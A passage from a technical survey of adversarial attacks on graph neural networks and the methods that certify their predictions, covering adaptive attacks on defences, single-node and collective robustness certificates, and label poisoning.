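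On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. The measure summarises accuracy over a range of attack budgets, and for attacks on the whole test set it counts only accuracy above that of a network that ignores the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24% on Cora-ML after changes to only 2% of the edges. The defences did this badly even though Mujkanovic and colleagues had retuned their settings to make them more robust without reducing clean accuracy. They also found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and networks with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust.

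The successful attacks reveal weaknesses in each defence. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, which is consistent with the fact that neither filters nor medians can restore a genuine neighbour. Against SVD-GCN, the most effective changes connected targets to nodes with many edges.

One reply is that real attackers rarely know which defence they face. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* takes this view and excludes attacks designed to evade a particular defence, although it does test a version of PR-BCD that uses the defended network's gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that attacks without such knowledge matter for security, because an adversary is unlikely to know everything about a model.

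An attacker doesn't always need to know which defence is in use. Altered graphs designed against one defence often worked well against others, particularly those designed against ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training. In the benchmark's results on Cora, the six serious attacks made GRAND misclassify only 12% to 14% of targets with one change, whereas the naive baseline, which uses no knowledge of the network, reached 34%. On Citeseer the baseline reached 45%, and the others at most 19%. The six attacks were computed on an undefended surrogate, so they chose changes poorly suited to GRAND, and their low success rates made it look more robust than it was.

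GRAND and the robust average still had an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. Geisler and colleagues had already attacked their own defence directly, which few others had done, and the newer attacks reduced its measured robustness further. The evidence comes mostly from two small citation networks, and the defences ranked differently on each. This evidence therefore doesn't overturn the result on the graph with 111 million nodes, but it gives good reason to expect a stronger attack to succeed on more than 30% of the targets there.

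GNNGuard's results are fairly strong evidence that, on citation networks, it protects against an outsider who can change one edge and knows nothing about the defence, but weak evidence that it protects against an insider or someone who can probe the system repeatedly.

### Few neighbours and unlike neighbours

Defences that compare a node's neighbours are weaker when the node has few of them. By the count above, a target with one link loses the protection of the Soft Median after two changes, while a target with a hundred links loses it after 101. Filtering has a similar problem, because cutting a low-degree node's only link leaves it with only its own features, and a false neighbour that passes the filter gets a large share of the weight. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the number of changes needed to flip a single prediction was usually proportional to the target's degree.

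*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* suggests concentrating protection on low-degree nodes instead of defending all nodes equally. These nodes are hard to protect using only information from their neighbourhood. Diffusion can bring in more distant nodes, but their weight still reaches the target only through its few links, and a new link takes a large share of that weight.

These defences are also weak under heterophily, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Similarity is then a poor sign of whether an edge is genuine, so a filter removes real edges along with false ones. In the extreme case, GNNGuard pruned the whole Chameleon graph. On Squirrel, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 35.7% under most attacks, whether they changed one edge or five, so the edge changes are very unlikely to have been the main cause of the errors. RUNG's rate was under 2% on both Wikipedia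 graphs, but after retraining on the altered graph it rose to 14% on Squirrel and 12% on Chameleon.

Payment networks can have both weaknesses. New accounts have few links, and a fraudster's genuine payments often go to honest customers whose features are quite different from the fraudster's. A filter that cuts those payments as suspicious would remove some evidence the classifier needs.

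## Proving that one prediction cannot be changed

Most of the defences in the previous section looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. A *certificate* avoids this problem because it is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, including one nobody has thought of yet, can change a prediction. The certificates in this section cover one target node at a time and a network with fixed weights, so they apply to evasion.

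### Robust, vulnerable or undecided

For each other class, the *worst-case margin* is the smallest value that the predicted class's score minus that class's score can take under any permitted change. If all these margins are positive, the prediction cannot change. Computing them exactly is hard because the number of possible altered graphs grows exponentially with the number of edges the attacker may change, so many methods compute lower bounds instead.

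A node is *proved robust* if the lower bound is positive, *proved vulnerable* if someone finds a permitted change that flips the prediction, and *undecided* otherwise. In the earlier example, *t* has a score difference of 0.69 on the clean graph. Suppose the lower bound is −0.3 and the best known attack reduces the difference to 0.1. The true worst case is then somewhere between −0.3 and 0.1, so *t* is undecided. A better bound or a better attack could settle it. An *exact* method settles every case, given enough time.

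A prediction can be certified even if it is wrong, so some studies report *certified accuracy*, the share of nodes that are both classified correctly and proved robust.

### Relaxing the network around the target

The first certificates for GCNs covered changes to features. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) lets the attacker flip up to *Q* words in total and up to *q* at any one node, while the graph stays fixed.

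The method starts by keeping only the part of the network that leads to the target, as local evaluation does. On PubMed, where each node has 500 word features and a target has about 60 nodes within two hops, this leaves about 30,000 possible flips to consider instead of almost 10 million.

What remains is still hard to minimise over because of the ReLU units. Zügner and Günnemann replace each unit with a looser condition that is easier to handle. They first work out the lowest and highest input, *R* and *S*, that the unit could receive under any permitted attack. For a unit at *a*, the highest input is its clean value plus the *Q* largest increases that flips at *a*, *t*, *c* and *d* could cause, with at most *q* flips at each node. If *R* and *S* have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. If *R* is negative and *S* is positive, the output *y* for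 an input *x* may take any value with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{S\,(x-R)}{S-R}$$

With *R* = −1 and *S* = 3, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.75, while the real unit gives exactly 0. The real output always satisfies the conditions, so minimising over this larger set of outputs gives a margin no higher than the true minimum. If that margin is positive, the node is robust.

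The relaxed problem is a linear program, and every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, whose values never exceed the original's minimum. Any permitted guess at the dual's solution therefore gives a valid lower bound on that minimum. A standard guess takes about as much computation as evaluating the cut-down network once per class. Solving the dual instead of guessing raises the average number of flips the method can certify by only 0.5 on Cora-ML and 2.3 on PubMed.

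The same calculation identifies the most harmful words. Zügner and Günnemann flip these words and run the real network. If the class changes, they have proved the node vulnerable. At most 30% of the nodes in their three graphs remained undecided at any value of *Q*.

The experiments used a two-layer GCN and let the attacker flip up to 1% of the words at each node. On Cora-ML that is about 29 words, so an attacker with 12 flips in total (*Q* = 12) could use them all on one node. With ordinary training and this budget, a quarter of the Cora-ML nodes and two thirds of the Citeseer nodes were proved vulnerable. A second training method adds a penalty whenever the lower bound on a node's margin is too small, including at unlabelled nodes.

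| Graph | Proved robust at 12 flips, ordinary training | Proved robust at 12 flips, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The gains come with almost no loss of accuracy, but they apply only to word changes. Neighbours' classes also mattered for robustness. On Cora-ML, almost every node that could withstand 50 or more flips had at least 80% of its two-hop neighbourhood in one predicted class. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) later produced tighter bounds for feature changes in less time.

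### PageRank certificates for edge changes

Edge changes are harder to certify against than word flips because they alter the averaging weights. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, found that the problem becomes manageable for a type of network that weights the nodes' class scores by personalised PageRank, as PPRGo does, but uses all nodes instead of only the top-ranked ones.

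A possible edge is *fragile* if the attacker can add or remove it, and fixed otherwise. If the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones, the attacker can only delete edges. A *global budget* limits the total number of changes. Edges are directed here, and a *local budget* limits the changes to the edges that a random walk can follow out of each node.

Because the network's output is a weighted average of fixed scores, the attacker's problem is to steer a random walk. Let $r_v$ be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the predicted class at node *v*, and let $\alpha$ be the restart probability. Define a value for each node by

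$$x_v = r_v + (1-\alpha)\;\underset{u \in N(v)}{\mathrm{mean}}\; x_u$$

The margin at *t* is then $-\alpha\,x_t$, so the attacker wants to make $x_t$ as large as possible. Adding a link from *v* to *j* raises $x_v$ exactly when $x_j$ is above the average value of *v*'s current neighbours, and removing a link raises it when the removed neighbour's value is below that average. The algorithm computes all the values, makes the best permitted changes at every node, and repeats until no change gives an improvement.

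When the only budgets are local, this procedure finds the true worst case, so no node stays undecided. The best changes at *v* don't depend on where the walk started, so one run serves every target in the graph. Cora-ML has seven classes, so at most 49 runs, one for each pair of classes, settle all its nodes. With 10,000 fragile edges, the procedure took a few rounds and a few seconds.

A global budget makes the problem NP-hard, because changes at different nodes share one allowance and the effect of each depends on how often a walk from the target reaches that node. Bojchevski and Günnemann relax this version to a linear program, which gives a lower bound but leaves some nodes undecided.

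PageRank weights have no *k*-hop limit, so locality depends only on the restart probability. When Bojchevski and Günnemann raised it from their default of 0.15, the number of robust nodes increased substantially, while accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

Their experiments are less informative about the nodes that are easiest to attack. The local budget for a node with *d* links was *d* − 11 + *s*, or zero if that is negative, where *s* sets the strength of the attack. At *s* = 5, an attacker could not change any link of a node with six links or fewer. They also did not let the attacker remove the edges of a spanning tree, which keep the graph connected. As expected, many more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them.

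### Exact verification, one layer at a time

The methods described so far either approximate the network or require a special kind of network. Liu and colleagues' GNNev gives exact answers for GraphSAGE networks that use ReLU and take the sum, maximum or mean over neighbours.

GNNev writes the network as a list of constraints. Each fragile edge gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it, and each state entry gets a numeric variable. The budgets limit the changes, and one more constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. If a solver proves that no values satisfy all the constraints, the node is robust.

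The number of constraints grows quickly with every hop, so Liu and colleagues add the layers backwards from the target. For a three-layer network on the example graph, they first give the solver only the last layer, which combines the states of *t*, *a* and *b*, along with upper and lower limits on those states computed in advance. If no states within the limits can change the prediction, *t* is robust and the solver can stop. Otherwise, they add the second layer, which computes those three states from the states of *t*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and finally the first, which brings in the features of *e*. If a solution still exists with all the layers included, it is an actual attack.

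Stopping early is safe because leaving out constraints can only make an attack easier to find. This mostly helps when the node is robust. With mean aggregation on Citeseer, adding layers gradually was faster than solving everything at once for 82% of the robust nodes.

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks on Cora, Citeseer and two fraud datasets, Amazon and Yelp. From each fraud dataset, they sampled 1,000 nodes with 2 to 200 others within three hops, which left out the densest neighbourhoods. In one test on Amazon, the attacker could change only the length of a username, between 1 and 10 characters. This was enough to flip 29.1% of the predictions of a mean-aggregation network.

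GNNev can check whether a prediction is robust to added edges, but its running time rises steeply with the number of fragile edges, so Liu and colleagues allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node. On Cora, a real attacker could choose among about 2,700 partners for the target node alone. Even if GNNev proves a node robust in this test, a link that the test did not include may still change its prediction.

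### Searching without a general solver

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* suggests that general solvers may not exploit the structure of the problem. Its tool, RobLight, instead searches through the undecided edges, running two quick checks at each step.

One check leaves every undecided edge as it was in the original graph and runs the network. If the prediction has changed, the search has found an attack. The other check computes upper and lower limits on every state that hold however the undecided edges are settled. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case, no attack on this branch can succeed. When neither check gives an answer, RobLight tries both options for one more edge and repeats the checks.

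Locality determines how much of the network each step has to recompute. By the reach rule, at layer $\ell$ of a *k*-layer network, settling an edge affects only nodes within $\ell - 1$ hops of it, and only nodes within $k - \ell$ hops of the target can still affect the prediction. For example, when RobLight settles *c*–*e* for a three-layer network and the target *t*, it has to update only *c* at layer 1, *a* at layer 2 and *t* at layer 3, which is three states instead of the 21 in a full pass. Settling the edges nearest the target first also saves time. Without this ordering, the average time on Cora with mean aggregation rose from 0.001 to 0.042 seconds, over the cases that all versions of the tool could solve.

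For four-layer mean networks on Cora, the study checked every node at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions. RobLight finished all 10,832 tasks, taking 0.11 seconds each on average. GNNev finished 7,473 within the 300-second limit, taking 24 seconds each on average. Liu and colleagues point out that one advantage of GNNev's approach is that its kind of solver can produce a proof that a separate program can check.

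RobLight can also find a node's exact *robustness radius*, the largest number of deletions guaranteed not to change its prediction. The shares below are calculated from these radii for the same four-layer mean networks.

| Deletions allowed | Proved robust on Cora | Proved robust on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 59% | 75% |
| 5 | 54% | 74% |
| Any number | 53% | 73% |

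Only 2 nodes on Cora and 18 on Citeseer remained undecided after ten minutes each. The shares level off because most nodes either keep their prediction under any deletions or change it after a few. Of the Cora nodes that deletions can flip, 42% need only one deletion and 86% need at most three. No finite radius exceeded 11 in any experiment.

These shares look better than they would on the graphs in earlier sections because the edges are directed and the average Cora paper has only two incoming links, so there is often little to delete. A paper with no incoming links is safe. The experiments also left out adding edges, which does the most damage on citation graphs.

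### Intercepting messages at random

Another way to get a certificate is to change the classifier so that an attacker's messages often fail to arrive. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2022) do this in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* by running a network on thousands of random copies of the graph. In each copy, they delete each edge with probability $p_d$ and replace each node's features by a neutral placeholder with probability $p_a$. The final prediction is the class the network predicts most often across the copies. The attacker controls a few nodes and may change their features in any way, but cannot change the edges.

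The proof compares the votes with and without the attack, using the same random copies. In any copy where no message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target, the network computes exactly the same output both times. So if $\Delta$ is the probability that at least one such message gets through, no class can gain or lose more than a share $\Delta$ of the votes. The prediction is safe if the winner's share $p_1$ and the runner-up's share $p_2$ satisfy

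$$p_1 - \Delta > p_2 + \Delta$$

We can work out $\Delta$ for one attacker node in the example graph and a two-layer network. If the attacker controls *t* itself, its features count unless the placeholder replaces them, so $\Delta = 1 - p_a$. If the attacker controls *a*, the edge *t*–*a* must also survive. If the attacker controls *c*, both *a*–*c* and *t*–*a* must survive. The deletions are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

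$$\Delta_a = (1-p_d)(1-p_a), \qquad \Delta_c = (1-p_d)^2(1-p_a)$$

Each extra hop adds a factor below one. Scholten and colleagues used $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$ in one experiment, which gives the following values.

| Attacker's node | Hops from *t* | Probability of getting through | Lead the winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 0 | 0.206 | 41 points |
| *a* or *b* | 1 | 0.142 | 28 points |
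| *c* or *d* | 2 | 0.098 | 20 points |
| *e* or *f* | 3, 4 | 0 | none |

Distance from the attacker protects the target only if few paths connect them. With *m* separate two-edge paths, the chance that at least one survives is $1-(1-(1-p_d)^2)^m$. In the earlier example, the target has ten neighbours that all link to the same node *w*. With the same settings, a message from *w* gets through with probability 0.206, almost the same as if the attacker controlled the target. For a message from any one neighbour, the probability is only 0.142, even though the neighbours are closer. This matches the influence distribution, in which *w* had far more weight than any neighbour.

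For several attacker nodes, Scholten and colleagues combine the highest values as if the paths were independent:

$$\Delta \le 1 - \prod_i (1-\Delta_i)$$

Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, no certificate is possible, even if every copy gives the same class. With the settings above, the limit is four attacker nodes one hop away or six nodes two hops away, assuming a single path from each.

In the same experiment, a network with learned attention weights kept 79% accuracy on Cora-ML. It reached this accuracy by passing the target's own features through a separate channel that the placeholder does not affect, so the guarantee does not cover changes to the target itself. In a test with other settings, certifying Cora-ML's test nodes with this method took 17 seconds plus 8 seconds of preparation, while an earlier smoothing method that did not use the network's structure took up to 25 minutes.

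The certificates hold with only 99% confidence, because the vote shares are estimated from random samples. They apply to the voting classifier, not the network it was built from. The main restriction is that the defender must know the true graph, because an attacker who can add edges can create as many new paths to the target as the budget allows.

### Voting over subgraphs

A voting defence does not need randomness. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the edges among a fixed number of subgraphs with a hash function, which always assigns the same edge to the same subgraph. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes. The network classifies the target once in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

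Each edge belongs to exactly one subgraph, so adding or deleting it can change at most one vote. That vote may move from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the target has 80 votes for one class and 20 for another, the prediction survives any 29 edge changes, which at worst leave the vote at 51 to 49. The guarantee is certain and holds for any network, because it depends only on the vote count.

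Locality matters here when the attacker changes or adds whole nodes. If a node has no edges in a subgraph, its features cannot reach any other node there. So if the attacker controls a node other than the one being classified, and that node has five links, they can affect at most five votes. This limit gives little protection when a new account links to hundreds of others. Li and Wang address this by splitting every edge into two one-way edges and assigning each to a subgraph by the node that sends the message. All messages from one node then travel in the same subgraph, so the node can change only one vote, however many links it has.

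About 70% of test nodes were both correctly classified and provably robust against 200 changed edges. The second way of splitting gave a similar result for 200 changed edges and nodes combined, with no limit on the number of links at each changed node. The method also ran on a graph of Amazon products with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges.

Each vote, however, uses very little of the graph. To survive 200 changes, the winning class needs a lead of at least 400 votes, which requires at least 400 subgraphs. A target with four links has a link in at most four of these. In the other 396 or more, it is isolated and the network uses only its own features. For nodes with so few links, the guarantee against 200 changes mostly protects a classifier that ignores the graph. Such a classifier works well where features alone identify the class, but poorly where the evidence is in the links, as it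 may be in fraud detection.

Voting can also certify predictions against attacks made before training, as in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026).

### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The methods prove different things about different classifiers, so their budgets are not directly comparable.

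| Method | Classifier | Changes tested | Proves vulnerability? | Cost | Certified budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | two-layer GCN | words | often | about one evaluation per class | 12 words for 54% of Cora-ML nodes |
| PageRank | PageRank averaging | edges | yes, with local budgets only | seconds for a whole graph | set by each node's degree |
| GNNev | three-layer GraphSAGE | features, deletions, a few listed additions | yes | seconds to minutes per node | up to 50 deletions, checked against one other class |
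| RobLight | four-layer GraphSAGE | deletions | yes | usually under a second per node | 1 deletion for 80% of Cora nodes, 3 for 59% |
| Interception | vote over random copies | all features of a few nodes | no | under half a minute for Cora-ML | a handful of nodes |
| Subgraph voting | vote over subgraphs | edges, nodes and features | no | one evaluation per subgraph | 200 changes for about 70% of nodes |

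For commonly used networks, the certificates for edge changes mostly cover deletions, but attackers also add edges. Zügner and colleagues gave their attacker eight changes against an average Cora-ML paper, and the 2026 benchmark allows one to five. RobLight and GNNev cover deletion budgets of this size. GNNev covers additions only from a short list, and no method in the table gives a usable guarantee for an ordinary GCN against an attacker who can link the target to any node in the graph.

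Better proofs cannot close all of this gap. When the attack budget is the target's number of links plus two, a certificate exists only if the prediction would stay the same without any of the target's real neighbours, so a network that depends on those neighbours cannot have one.

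## Proving that many predictions hold at once

We can turn certificates for single nodes into a guarantee for a whole graph by testing every node against the same budget and counting the ones that pass. The count is a valid lower bound on how many predictions hold at once, but it is usually far too low. RobLight proved 59% of Cora's nodes robust against three deletions. An attacker can flip the prediction for almost any one of the other 1,100 nodes with some set of three deletions, but could hardly flip them all with the same three.

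The simple count lets the attacker prepare a different altered graph for every node, although there is only one graph and one budget. Write $f_n(G)$ for the class that the network gives node *n* on graph *G*, and let $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_n \min_{G'} \mathbb 1\big[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\big] \;\le\; \min_{G'} \sum_n \mathbb 1\big[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\big]$$

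where $G'$ ranges over the graphs the attacker can produce. The left side chooses the worst graph separately for each node, and the right side chooses one graph for all of them. A *collective certificate* is a lower bound on the right side. Schuchardt and colleagues proposed the first one in 2021, and it depends on locality.

### Ignoring changes outside the field

Suppose the attacker changes features, and let $\psi_{nm}$ be 1 if the features of node *m* can affect the prediction for *n*, and 0 otherwise. In a two-layer network on the example graph, the field of *t* is *t*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the field of *f* is *f*, *e* and *c*. To flip both predictions, an attacker has to change the features of *c*, the only node in both fields, or split the budget between the two fields.

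The certificate uses a lemma that if a single-node certificate covers the changes inside a node's field, the prediction holds however many changes there are outside it. To prove this, we can undo every change outside the field of *n* in any altered graph $G'$. The prediction for *n* stays the same, because nothing outside the field can affect it. The resulting graph differs from the original only inside the field, by a number of changes that the single-node certificate covers, so the prediction is the same on the original graph too.

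### Dividing up the attacker's budget

For each node, let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes that its single-node certificate does not cover. The attacker makes $b_m$ changes at each node *m*, and *r* in total. By the lemma, the prediction for *n* can change only if at least $p_n$ of them fall inside its field. The worst case is therefore the solution of

$$\min_{b,\,t}\; \sum_n t_n \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_m \psi_{nm}\,b_m \ge p_n(1-t_n), \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

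where every $b_m$ is a whole number and every $t_n$ is 0 or 1. The first condition allows $t_n$ to be 0 only if the attacker has spent at least $p_n$ inside the field of *n*. The minimum is the number of predictions certain to survive. It may be lower than the true number, because a prediction that lacks a certificate may still be safe.

Programs with whole-number variables can take a very long time to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues also let the variables take fractional values. Like the relaxations for single nodes, this gives a linear program whose answer is still a lower bound on the true minimum. That minimum is a whole number, so we can round the bound up.

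### Ten nodes and five changes

Suppose ten nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap, breaking each prediction takes two changes, and the attacker can make five. Counting the predictions that can be certified individually gives zero, because five changes are enough to break any one of them. But the attacker can break at most two at once, since the fifth change is not enough to break a third, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least eight hold. The linear program lets the attacker break 2.5 predictions, leaving 7.5, which rounds up to eight.

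The collective certificate gains less when receptive fields overlap. If the ten nodes form five pairs and the nodes in each pair share a field, every two changes break two predictions, and only six survive. If all ten nodes share one field, two changes break all ten predictions, and the collective certificate is no better than the simple count.

Adding GCN layers makes receptive fields overlap. For example, suppose the nodes form a ring and the two-change threshold stays fixed. Each field contains one node without averaging over neighbours, three with one GCN layer, and five with two.

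| Layers | Nodes in each field | Most predictions that 5 changes can break | Certified in a ring of 10 | Certified in a ring of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 98 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 94 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

How much an extra layer weakens the certificate thus depends on how large the receptive fields are compared with the graph. The table gives the whole-number solutions. In the ring of ten with one layer, the linear program assigns half a change to each node and certifies three predictions instead of four.

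In a real network the threshold can also change with depth. The 2021 experiments cannot show the combined effect because all their models have two layers.

### Feature changes on Citeseer

On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. This average is the sum of the certified accuracies at every budget of one or more changes.

A rough calculation makes a jump of this size plausible. Citeseer has 2,110 papers in the version common in this research, and an average paper has about 15 papers within two hops. If it takes eight changes in a paper's field to break its prediction, and each change falls in the fields of 15 papers, then breaking every prediction takes about 2,110 × 8/15, or 1,100 changes. If the certified share fell steadily to zero over that range, the average would be about 560. The measured figure is lower, as we would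 expect when an attacker can start at hubs, where a change falls in the fields of far more than 15 papers.

The figure of 351 does not mean that any single paper is safer. An attacker who cares about one node can spend the whole budget in its receptive field, where the only guarantee is the single-node certificate. The program also guarantees only how many predictions survive, not which ones. It is useful when the classifier must remain accurate as a whole, for example on a platform that labels millions of posts.

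### Edge changes and growing fields

For edge deletions, the same program applies with edges in place of nodes. If a single deletion inside a node's field can break its prediction in the two-layer mean network on the example graph, the simple count is zero. But deleting *a*–*c* affects only *t*, *a*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and no other deletion affects more than five nodes, so the collective certificate covers two of the seven predictions. With two deletions, *t*–*a* and *c*–*e*, the attacker can affect all seven, so the collective certificate covers none. On large sparse graphs, one deletion affects a far smaller share of the nodes, and Schuchardt and colleagues certified many more predictions collectively than one by one.

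This advantage disappears when the attacker can add edges, because the field must then include everything that could affect the prediction in any graph the attacker can produce. Suppose the field of *t* left out *e*–*f*, and the attacker deleted that edge and added *t*–*f*. The program would count one change in the field instead of two, and it could wrongly certify *t*.

An attacker who can add two edges anywhere can bring any pair of nodes into *t*'s receptive field by linking *t* to one node and linking the two to each other. Every pair then belongs to every node's receptive field, so every change counts against every node and the program returns the simple count.

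That is too pessimistic. By the reach rule, one new edge on Cora typically affects about ten nodes in a two-layer mean network. An attacker who wants a distant edge to affect a prediction must also connect it to the target node, and a fixed list of receptive fields doesn't account for the extra changes this takes.

### New nodes with new edges

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, avoid fixed receptive fields by making the attacker's edges variables in the optimisation program. After training, the attacker adds new nodes, each with any features and a limited number of edges. The classifier takes a vote over random copies of the graph, as message interception does. Each copy omits each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$.

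A message then crosses one edge with probability $q = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$, and a path of two edges with probability $q^2$. If $m_1$ one-edge paths and $m_2$ two-edge paths lead from new nodes to a target, the probability that any message arrives is at most

$$1-(1-q)^{m_1}(1-q^2)^{m_2}$$

The prediction is safe as long as this is less than half the winning class's lead in the vote. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a weighted sum of $m_1$ and $m_2$, so the attacker again has a limited number of links to divide among the targets. Links between new nodes still produce products of two unknowns, which Lai and colleagues replace with linear conditions. For 140 new nodes and 100 targets, their better version needs about 14,000 extra variables, compared with about two million for a standard method. It solves in about a minute.

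The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified Citeseer nodes that the method certified with $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$, when each new node may have four links.

| New nodes | Certified one by one | Certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

With these settings *q* is 0.02, so a target with a unanimous vote loses its guarantee once 35 new nodes link to it directly. Twenty new nodes are too few to do this to any target, but fifty are enough for whichever one the attacker picks, which explains the fall from 100% to zero. However, 140 new nodes have only 560 links in total, enough for 16 targets at 35 links each. That would leave 84% certified, close to the measured 81.2%.

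The collective figure is lower for 20 new nodes because the linear program can count a prediction as partly broken. Both methods use the same vote, so a defender can compute both figures and keep the larger one.

These guarantees come from classifiers that drop most messages between nodes. A neighbour's message arrives in only 2% of the copies, so an average Citeseer paper, with 3.5 links, receives no messages from its direct neighbours in about 93% of them. Lai and colleagues discarded settings that were less accurate than a network without the graph, but the remaining classifiers still depend mostly on each node's own features.

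### Networks that depend weakly on everything

Some networks, such as APPNP, don't have small receptive fields. APPNP's PageRank weights make each prediction depend, however weakly, on every node in its connected component, so the 2021 certificate gives only the simple count. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such networks.

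Ordinary randomized smoothing adds the same amount of random noise to the whole input and combines the network's outputs over many noisy copies. More noise gives stronger guarantees but lowers accuracy. Localized smoothing uses a different noise pattern for each node or group of nodes, with little noise on the nearby features that matter most to the prediction and much more on distant ones. This preserves the information needed for the prediction, and changes to the distant features have little effect.

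Each prediction then gets a weight $w_{nm}$ for every node *m*, which is small where the noise is strong, and a threshold $\eta_n$. The prediction holds as long as

$$\sum_m w_{nm}\,b_m < \eta_n$$

This has the same form as the condition in the budget program, but with graded weights instead of zeros and ones. The 2021 certificate for smoothed models is the special case in which every nonzero weight has the same fixed value.

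Suppose each of the ten nodes from the earlier example has a weight of 1 on its own features and a small weight on each other node's features, with a threshold of 2 and a budget of five changes. If the small weight is 0.2, the attacker can still break only two predictions, and eight hold. At 0.3, one change at each of five nodes breaks those five predictions, because each node's own change contributes 1 and the other four add 1.2. At 0.4, five changes anywhere break all ten. Weak dependence on distant nodes therefore lets the attacker break few extra predictions until its total effect approaches the threshold.

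Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method with APPNP on Citeseer against attackers who change features. They divided the graph into five clusters and randomly deleted features, with higher probabilities in the clusters less closely related to the target's own. Against feature deletions, some of these models had average certifiable budgets up to three times as large as those of ordinarily smoothed models. The most accurate of them was about seven percentage points more accurate than the best ordinarily smoothed model.

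The results were more mixed on Cora-ML, where the average budget for deletions rose by at least 50% but accuracy fell by 8.6 points. A milder setting raised the budget by 20% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

They also ran a six-layer GCN on Citeseer, whose receptive fields cover most or all of the graph. Localized smoothing still gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness against feature deletions, with average budgets at least 50% larger in some cases. Against feature additions, some ordinarily smoothed models had stronger certificates. A deep GCN may be less local than APPNP, because it averages evenly over each neighbourhood. The single-node certificates seem to be the larger problem. Their average budgets for additions were at least 50% smaller than the best from ordinary smoothing, and the program could not close that gap.

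So depth weakens the collective gain but does not necessarily remove it, as long as influence still fades with distance. One six-layer network on a small graph is weak evidence for how far this extends. The method must also divide its random samples among the noise patterns, which makes each estimate less precise. In pixel-labelling tests with 15 patterns, most of the method's advantage disappeared when ordinary smoothing used the same total number of samples.

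### One set of flipped training labels

A collective certificate can help even when it cannot use receptive fields. An attacker who flips training labels changes the weights, which every prediction uses, but still has to choose one set of flips for all nodes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) computes the worst such set exactly for very wide networks. Training these networks is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, so the paper can write training and attack as a single optimisation problem.

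On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes, certifying predictions one by one guaranteed none of them against four label flips, for any of the graph networks tested. Certifying them collectively guaranteed more than 40% for each network in the main comparison. A GCN kept 86% of its predictions after one flip, 56% after two and 47% after three. Because the collective method is exact, the worst set of flips really does change the rest.

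Different test nodes evidently need different flips, so the attacker has to compromise even though all the nodes share the same weights. The share of safe predictions also levels off. For two of the networks, it fell by less than one percentage point between four flips and five, which Sabanayagam and colleagues cannot fully explain. They calculated the collective results on samples of 50 test nodes, and the method does not scale beyond graphs about the size of Cora-ML.

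## Cases where distant changes do matter

A flipped training label can change predictions anywhere in the graph because training uses the labels to set the weights, which all nodes share. The reach rule for edge changes does not cover this case because its proof holds the weights fixed. The rule also assumes that messages travel only along the graph's own edges, so distant changes can matter when messages travel any other way. They can also matter in a network with many layers, where the rule excludes few changes.

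### How training carries a change across the graph

Suppose the linear two-layer model with mean normalisation is trained on the example graph with *f* as the only labelled node, and a certain word occurs only at *e* and *t*. Node *e* has 5/12 of the weight in the average at *f*, so the word has a value of 5/12 at *f*, and training raises the word's weight for the class of *f*. The word then also counts towards that class at *t*, where its value is 13/36.

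Now suppose that an attacker deletes the word from *e* before training. Let $z_{vj}$ be the value of word *j* in the average at *v*, and let $p_{vc}$ be the network's probability that *v* belongs to class *c*. The gradient that training follows for the word's weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_{jc}} = \sum_{v\ \text{labelled}} z_{vj}\,\big(p_{vc}-\mathbb 1[c=c_v]\big)$$

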